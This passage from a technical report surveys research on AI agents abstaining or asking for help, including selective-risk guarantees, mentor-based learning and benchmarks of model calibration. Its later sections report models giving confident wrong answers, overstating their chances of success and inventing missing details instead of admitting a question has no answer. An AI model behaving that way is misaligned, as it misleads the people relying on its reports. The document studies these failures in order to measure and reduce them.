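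Abstaining also discards any partial information the model has. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) proposes giving a vaguer answer instead. For example, a model whose answers are split between Los Angeles and New York when asked for the largest city in the United States could reply that it is a coastal city. The method samples many answers, groups them into increasingly large sets, and has a model write a claim that covers each set. Calibration data then determine how vague the claims must be to meet a target error rate. A small model with 7 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions by answering less specifically. This method suits questions better than actions, because an agent making a payment must choose a specific supplier.

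### Why real systems fall short of the ideal curve

A guarantee on errors is of little use if the system has to hand back most of its work to meet it. How much it hands back depends on how close its curve is to the curve for perfect ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between the two curves the selective classification gap. Agent B keeps 74% of its tasks. With perfect ranking it would make no errors at that coverage, so its gap there equals its selective risk of 2.7%. Rabanser and Papernot bound the gap from above by a sum of five terms.

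| Source of the gap | Example with invoices | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the task | A smudged amount could be 150 or 750 | Cleaner data, where it exists |
| Limited ability | The agent misapplies a tax rule | A stronger model |
| Ranking error | The agent is surest of an invoice it gets wrong | A better confidence signal |
| Small samples | A few hundred past invoices give an unreliable threshold | More past cases |
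| Imperfect training and distribution shift | Suppliers change their invoice format | Better training, and adjustment to the new tasks |

The terms overlap, since a stronger model often ranks its cases better too, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

Most of the experiments used image classifiers. Temperature scaling is a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. On a benchmark with 100 categories, it improved calibration for all three networks tested but left the gap largely unchanged, because it barely alters the order of the cases. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks does alter the order, and it reduced the gap the most.

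They also describe a way to check for remaining ranking error, which is to train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the first model is not using all the available warning signs. If no such model can do better, the ranking is already close to the best possible.

They also found that larger networks came closer to their own ideal curves than smaller ones did, so the larger networks were better at ranking as well as at the task itself. This is a problem for anyone hoping to replace a strong agent with a weaker, more cautious one, because the weaker agent would need to be better at ranking to win. An office that compares two agents from different developers may still find an exception.

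### Agents that may ask for help

Threshold methods don't change the agent after an abstention. An agent that learns from the answers it receives should need to ask less and less often. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out conditions for this kind of learning. The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. For each case it receives, it must either predict the answer or say "I don't know" and then learn the answer. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than a set tolerance. The learner must keep the chance of a failed run below δ and the number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed limit.

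One of their examples is a bar with ten regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain other customer is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict which evenings will end in a fight, without knowing who the two are. There are 90 possible pairs of fighter and peacekeeper. The owner predicts only when all the pairs not yet ruled out give the same answer, and otherwise says "I don't know" and watches what happens. Each such evening rules out at least one pair, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorizing the outcome for every possible group of customers could take 1,024 evenings.

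The logic is the same as in El-Yaniv and Wiener's error-free system, but the result holds even if an adversary chooses each case after seeing what the learner did before. It assumes that the true rule is in the known set. If it isn't, the limit on "I don't know" replies still applies, but the predictions may be wrong. Nobody can list the rules that a language model might be following when it handles an invoice, so there is no direct way to apply the method to a language model.

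The number of questions can also be very large. For one simple family of rules on 40 yes-or-no features, a learner that is free to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a million times. Random outcomes increase the number further. An agent would need to see 738 outcomes to estimate its success rate on one kind of invoice to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, using the formula (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

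*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent that can cause irreparable harm while it learns. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these probabilities, and their product is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The goal is for that chance to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which the agent asks falls to zero.

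An agent that asks a mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps provably cannot guarantee, in general, that it will avoid catastrophe. Suppose situations fall into a great many groups, and what is safe in one group gives no clue about any other. The agent will eventually face most groups without ever having asked about them, and it will guess wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

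The authors then show that two assumptions make it possible. The mentor's way of acting must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. And what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one, which they call *local generalization*. Writing μ(x, y) for the chance that action y avoids catastrophe in situation x, and π for the mentor's policy, they require

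|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L. The algorithm learns to imitate the mentor, but it asks for help when the action it is about to take is one the mentor has never shown it in a similar situation. Learning limits how many mistakes it makes, and asking limits how bad each one can be.

The result applies to the very long run. If each situation is described by n numbers, the count of questions an agent asks over T steps grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent would ask on about 10% of a million steps if n is 1, and on about 72% if n is 10, which is still too few numbers to describe an invoice.

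### When future tasks differ from the tested ones

The main objection to the threshold guarantees is that they assume future tasks will resemble the tested ones. Suppose an office tests an agent on domestic invoices and sets a threshold that gives a selective risk of 2%. If half the invoices the agent keeps next quarter are foreign, and it gets 10% of the foreign ones wrong, selective risk rises to 6%. The original guarantee was correct but covered only domestic invoices.

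*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early study of this problem in question-answering systems that may receive questions from outside their training domain. Rabanser and Papernot have since measured the effect of such shifts on image classifiers, by degrading test images by increasing amounts and by testing a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew, the classifiers fell further below their ideal curves. They made more errors and became worse at identifying which cases they would get wrong, so abstention became less reliable as the need for it grew.

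If the office knows how the mix of tasks has changed, it can correct for the change. Rabanser and Papernot suggest giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. This works only if the record contains such cases, so it won't help with foreign invoices if the office has never tested its agent on them.

An agent may also cause the shift itself. Errors tend to come in streaks, so an agent that has erred soon meets situations that are rare in successful runs. Setting the threshold on whole tasks instead of single steps partly solves this. If each task starts afresh and the agent runs exactly as it will in use, the test runs already include the effects of its own mistakes. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), which applies risk-coverage curves to small agents in simulated environments, gives another reason for caution about single steps. All the steps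 in a run share its outcome, so treating them as independent cases understates the uncertainty.

"Exactly as in use" is a strict condition. If a person answers the agent's question and the agent continues, the rest of the run will differ from any test run in which nobody answered. Replacing the model also changes the runs, as it did in the *CURA* tests.

Testing whole tasks, however carefully, doesn't make them exchangeable when one task affects later ones. An agent that enters the same supplier twice in the ledger makes that supplier's later invoices harder to process. Fraudsters who discover which invoices the agent pays without question will send more like them.

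Plaut, Zhu and Russell's first paper allows situations to depend on the agent's past actions, but it compares the agent with the mentor only in the situations the agent meets. An agent can do well by that standard even after it has made success impossible. Suppose its first choice leads either to permanent success or to permanent failure. If it chooses badly, all later actions are equally poor, so from then on it does as well as the mentor would in its place.

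Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, close this loophole by starting the agent and the mentor in the same situation, letting each follow its own path, and comparing their total rewards. Under this comparison, an agent that makes the bad first choice does worse than a sensible mentor at every later step. They prove that an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero. The result requires local generalization to apply to the consequences of actions too, so that an agent that acts almost like the mentor ends up in almost the same situations.

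The agent would still ask for help often, on about 53% of a million steps if ten numbers describe each situation. It must also see its situation in full and measure exactly how similar that situation is to earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. An invoice agent would need to know whether a new supplier's invoice is unusual in a way that affects the payment. If it could do that reliably, it would already be good at deciding when to stop.

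## Do language models know when a single answer is wrong?

A confidence score's discrimination is easiest to test on single questions with known answers, where no tools or earlier steps complicate the result.

### Asking a model for its own probability

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an early Anthropic study of whether language models know when an answer is wrong. The models studied had up to 52 billion parameters and are long obsolete. The researchers tried two ways of getting a probability from a model.

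P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The model answers a question, then sees its answer followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". P(True) is the probability it gives to "(A)". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated. It improved further on short-answer tasks when the model saw five of its own attempts at a question before judging one of them. Models of every size were better at judging the answers of smaller models, probably because a model tends to assign high probability to its own mistakes.

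The other, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, estimated before the model answers the question. The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained an extra output to predict how often the model would be right. An agent needs an estimate like this when deciding whether to start a task. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
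|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The model's training on trivia carried over only partly to other tasks, and its calibration on them was often poor. Word problems were new to the model in both columns, so 0.75 is the best guide to how such a predictor would do on unfamiliar tasks.

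Kadavath and colleagues also briefly examined models further trained on human feedback, as chatbots are. These models appeared badly calibrated, but dividing their raw scores by 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Models that can partly tell which questions they can answer correctly still give confident wrong answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) attributes these errors to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't reliably reproduce one that it has seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a freshly pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

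Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while abstaining earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers use these scores to choose models and training methods. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

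The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right expects to score

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only when q is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. This is Chow's rule again, with c/L equal to 1 − t.

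Human exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add an *open rubric*, which states the scoring in the question itself. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

In February 2026, researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a check in which it answered twice and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The accuracy figures come from the paper, and the other figures are derived from its scores.

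| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Wrong answers caught | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | 33% | 8% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With an open rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero, where the check instead chose the better of the two answers.

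Under the normal model used earlier for agent B, the check performs like a confidence score with an AUROC of about 0.86 for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and between 0.75 and 0.8 for the other two, all below the 0.965 that agent B needed. Claude Opus 4.5 had already declined about a third of the questions without the check, which may have removed the errors that were easiest to catch.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Fewer than 75% of their answers were right even under a rubric that called for answers only above 75% confidence. The paper acknowledges that few users state a confidence threshold in practice, though an office could write one into its agent's instructions.

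### The same questions, with and without guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Selective risk (derived) | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26k and o4-mini scores 24 − 75k. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher when k is above about 0.04, so o4-mini is the better choice for an office only if about 25 wrong answers do less harm than one right answer does good.

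GPT-5-thinking-mini still got more than half of its attempted answers wrong. Once k exceeds 0.85, its score is negative, and a system that refuses every question beats both models.

Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and got somewhat different figures. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. These figures put the break-even penalty for a wrong answer at about 0.08. When they told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini attempted nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

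These last figures are close to what this report calls raw success rates, and they show that GPT-5-mini was not the less able model. It scored lower only because it declined to guess. The comparison therefore supports penalizing errors, but it isn't an example of a weaker model beating a stronger one by abstaining.

The same figures show how well GPT-5-mini chose when to abstain. When it was allowed to abstain, 43% of its answers were right, compared with only about 9% of the additional answers it gave when told to guess. Abstaining avoided about 73% of the errors it would have made by answering every question and gave up about 27% of the right answers, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81.

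### Error rates and coverage in current models

For current models, the broadest results come from a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote hard factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search tools. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but doesn't say how much better, so this is not an open rubric. The benchmark's two measures of error are

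net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (all questions − right)

The second is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first on accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1, with 68% accuracy and a net score of 46, answered 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it didn't answer correctly. If w is the percentage wrong, the percentage right is 54 + w and w = 0.11 × (46 − w), so Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 4.6% wrong.

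| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% (derived) |
| Wrong | 22% (derived) | 4.6% (derived) |
| Declined or partly right | 10% (derived) | 37% (derived) |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% (derived) | 11% |

If an office treats partly right answers as handed back, the selective risk is about 24% for Fable 5.1 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In the notation used for agents A and B, Gemini 4 Carbon is cheaper whenever L is more than about 1.5c, so it is the better choice at almost any realistic cost of error, even though it gets fewer questions right. This may not show that abstention can make up for a lower success rate, because 59% is not Gemini 4 Carbon's raw success rate. It might have got some of the declined questions right if it had guessed, as GPT-5-mini did, so it may not be much less knowledgeable than Fable 5.1.

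Both models score far higher than those from a year earlier. When Jackson and colleagues launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best net score among 36 models was 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is larger than the difference in scores. The ranking also keeps changing. By 17 November 2026, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

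A low hallucination rate can be misleading without coverage. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate on the previous version of the benchmark, at 1%. This model has only about one billion parameters and is unlikely to know many answers to expert questions, so it presumably declined almost all of them. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and that score would have put it fourth of the 36 models in 2025.

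The same caution applies to larger models. In November, Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. But Argon's net score was not among the top three, and since it made so few errors, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis' main index, a widely used ranking, now gives some credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the index's weight to accuracy on these questions and 5% to a low hallucination rate.

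### What models say when asked how sure they are

An office can also ask for a model's confidence as a percentage and set its own threshold. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models in July on 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Two models scored better than the human tester, and several scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its confidence accordingly. More reasoning effort generally helped, but newer models were not always better than older ones.

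Some models report almost the same confidence for every answer. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September test of question answering from documents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. An office that released every answer above 90% confidence would release nearly all of them, and about 18% of those would be wrong. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more. It was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in irrelevant material.

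Small models' stated confidence can be a much worse guide to whether an answer is right. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.47). About 68% of its factual answers were wrong and highly confident. Three other models of similar size had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52.

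*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested much harder problems. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast which open mathematical conjectures it could resolve, with an AUROC of 0.71. However, forecasting the outcome of a long piece of work is a different problem from judging a finished answer.

### Questions that nobody could answer

The questions so far have answers, though the model might not know them. Other questions have no answer, or lack a detail needed to reach one. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's dose from a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. These questions test whether a model recognizes missing information rather than its own lack of ability.

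*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated facts, and missing context. The researchers tested 20 models, such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded. The models recognized nearly all the questions as unanswerable in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none in a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

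Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained on 24% fewer of the unanswerable questions on average. This happened even in mathematics, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. The models often invented the missing detail and carried on. Their written reasoning expressed doubt more often than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but do not state this in their answers.

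This effect probably arises because the training rewards correct final answers but not recognizing that a question has no answer. If so, reasoning doesn't inevitably cause the effect, and changing how agents are rewarded might correct it. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals. However, the evidence on reasoning training comes from only two models, and the software that graded the answers agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

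Tests of newer models use a narrower method. Researchers remove the correct option from a multiple-choice question and check whether the model abstains. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), an October test of eight models on Arctic science, found that removing the correct answer raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate rose the most, from 63% to 74%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose by almost as much. For the other six, the increase was too small to rule out chance.

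The models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was present than in how much that rate rose when it was missing. With the correct answer present, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. A high abstention rate therefore mostly reflects a general tendency to abstain. ChatGPT Astra's 11-point rise corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59 for distinguishing questions with the correct answer from those without it. This may understate how well the models can identify questions they can't answer, since abstaining on those questions is reasonable whether or not the correct answer is listed.

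In September 2026, *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* found larger differences between models. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model tested, wrongly chose an answer for 17% of the unanswerable questions on a reading test, where the passage contained the evidence. The rate was 38% on graduate-level science questions and 54% on medical questions with images. Qwen models chose an answer for at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on every test.

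## Can agents predict that a whole task will fail?

Predicting whether an agent will complete a task is harder than judging whether an answer is correct, because much of what decides the outcome may not have happened yet. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, has to find the right file, change it and avoid breaking anything else. It can state its confidence at any point. A forecast made before the agent starts helps an office decide whether to assign the task. A forecast made partway through can justify interrupting the agent, and one made at the end helps the office decide whether to accept the result.

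Even an agent that knew its exact chance of success on every task could not perfectly predict which tasks it would fail, because it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times and found that agents often fail to repeat a success. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the rest, and knows which are which. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but their AUROC would be only 0.74. This limit no longer applies once the agent has finished and can inspect the result. Hathidara therefore measures separately whether an agent knows which tasks it will fail and whether it can tell failed attempts from successful ones at the same task.

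### Forecasts on 100 programming tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared forecasts from all these stages. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded, attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the chance of success in four ways:

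- Before the work, it read the task and the existing code.
- During the work, it read the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
- After the work, it reviewed the finished change to the code, known as a patch.
- In a variant of this review, it had instructions to look for bugs before giving a probability.

The forecasting agent could read files but not run code. The table leaves out forecasts made during the work. Some of the predicted rates in the table come from adding the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate.

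| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

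Every forecast in the table is too high by at least 20 percentage points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

The AUROC figures are imprecise, but they are far below the 0.9 or more that agent B needed. For forecasts made before the work starts, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both intervals include or nearly include 0.5, the score for random guessing, and neither reaches 0.8.

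All three models ranked tasks slightly better before seeing the patch than after reviewing it, but no single difference is statistically significant, so this may be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch makes the reviewer give less weight to how hard the task is. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the setting's exact name. After reading the patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed.

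Asking the reviewer to look for bugs partly counteracts this. On another task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer read further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave the patch a 25% chance. That patch failed too. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

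Agents' forecasts of success fell as they worked, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, which is below its success rate. The drop was not a sign of failure, because its confidence fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and 38 points on those that failed. Its AUROC also declined, from 0.62 to 0.52. An office that stopped runs after a sharp drop would have stopped successful ones at least as readily as failing ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

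### What rescaling fixes

Searching for bugs made GPT-5.2-Codex better calibrated, but only because it lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount, 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that did not. Subtracting a constant from every forecast would have had nearly the same effect.

A simple correction did much better. Platt scaling replaces a stated score s with

1 / (1 + e^−(As + B))

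where A and B are constants fitted to past results. It reduced the expected calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews from 42 points to 1, while the search for bugs only reduced it to 30. Overconfidence of this kind is therefore cheap to correct, although an office should expect a larger error on new tasks than on those used for the fit.

The correction leaves the ranking of tasks unchanged, as halving the figures did in the invoice example, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. Under the normal model used for agent B, about two thirds of the corrected forecasts would lie between 29% and 42%. An office that accepts work only above 80% confidence would hand back every task. If it set the threshold to catch 90% of failures, it would keep about 12 tasks in 100, and more than half of those would be wrong.

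Looking for bugs may have helped the other two models distinguish failures from successes. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 16 and 8. With 100 tasks, either difference could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining forecasts made before and after the work. Taking the higher forecast gave the best ranking for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.65. It also gave the worst calibration, because it always kept the more optimistic forecast. An office with enough past results could use this ranking and correct the forecasts against those results.

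### Accepting or declining paid work

A model whose stated estimates of its chance of success are too high might still choose sensibly which tasks to take on. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models contracts to write short Python programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it did not. Declining cost nothing, so accepting made sense only if the chance of success was above 50%.

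The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. A model would earn nothing on average by accepting every contract, and nothing by declining them all. A model that perfectly predicted its own successes and failures would earn 50 cents per contract. Each model received nine contracts in a row and saw the result of each one it accepted. The researchers repeated this 512 times per model.

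The models' decisions were consistent with their own estimates of success, allowing for some aversion to risk. But the estimates were too high, so the models accepted work they should have declined. This suggests that the fault lies in the estimates and not in how models act on them, so an office could improve an agent's decisions by correcting its estimates.

Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made almost no profit. Even after nine contracts, every model's average estimate was above 50%.

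The gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, and weak discrimination limits how large such gains can be. At an AUROC of 0.65, the maximum profit under the normal model is about 11 cents per contract, out of a possible 50.

These models are now old. The researchers had also switched off any hidden reasoning, which could have let a model solve the problem before giving its forecast.

### How late does confidence become informative?

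Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models longer programming tasks and asked for a forecast after every tool call. The AUROC was clearly higher at the end than at the first step for only four of the ten, even though the agents had learned more about the task by then. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, then slowly on the others as well, so the difference between the two shrank. Models that reasoned at length were no better at forecasting than those that did not.

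This is the opposite of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues observed. The difference may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for forecasts, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate one. The tasks and models also differed. In both cases, whether average confidence rose or fell was a poor guide to the outcome.

The clearest evidence on when agents can predict failure comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five open-weight models, including GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.6, as web-search agents on three sets of difficult questions. The agents reported their confidence at every step. The average AUROC of this confidence was about 0.60 halfway through a run, still below 0.70 at 90% of the run, and 0.85 at the end. Measures based on the probabilities of the model's words did worse, and combining several measures did not help.

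Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On one of the question sets, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search poorly predicts whether its final answer will be correct if it later abandons that line. Before the last change, the correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15. Five steps after it, the correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5.

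The practical difference is large. Suppose an office flags every run with confidence below 90%. These approximate figures are for 100 runs, of which 62 fail, and are derived from the averages that Li and colleagues report.

| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Runs flagged | 93 | 54 |
| Failures caught | 60 | 47 |
| False alarms | 34 | 6 |
| Failures missed | 2 | 15 |

Flagging runs at the halfway point would stop nearly all of them. Flagging them at the end is much more selective, but about a third of the 46 answers the office accepts would still be wrong.

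Li and colleagues recommend letting a run finish, then starting again if confidence is low. For the same number of steps, this gave more correct answers than interrupting runs partway. The approach suits web searches, because reading a page changes nothing. But an agent that sends payments may already have sent a wrong one by the time its confidence becomes informative.

However, failure may be predictable earlier when an agent's actions change things. On command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point, which is better than in web searches. The agents changed direction less often on these tasks, probably because commands alter files and so restrict what the agent can do next. The predictions are still too weak for frequent checks, since false alarms add up over the steps of a run.

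The reviewers in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. The web-search agents did far better at the end of a run. This may be because a search agent can often check whether an answer fits every clue in the question. It also has the whole run to draw on, while those reviewers saw only the patch and the surrounding code.

### Calibration has improved more than ranking

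Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web research and work with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. After each task, the agent reviewed its work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. On GAIA, newer agents had mainly become better at estimating how often they fail, so an office that looked only at calibration would wrongly conclude that they had become better at recognizing their failures.

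On GAIA, most models could raise their accuracy at least modestly by abstaining when their confidence was low. On τ-bench, discrimination has improved from a very low starting point, but most models could not do better than abstaining at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better, and 26 tasks is a small sample for judging any single model.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failure is easier to predict on τ-bench because it allows fewer kinds of action and because the simulated customer's replies may give the agent a hint. On GAIA, an agent has to deal with the open web, where difficulties are harder to foresee, which is discouraging for work outside a controlled setting.

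Errors in a benchmark can also make agents look overconfident. Of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 had faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. An agent that solves such a task and is rightly confident still counts as wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, predictability improved more than any other aspect of reliability, mostly because calibration improved.

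### Models released since mid-2026

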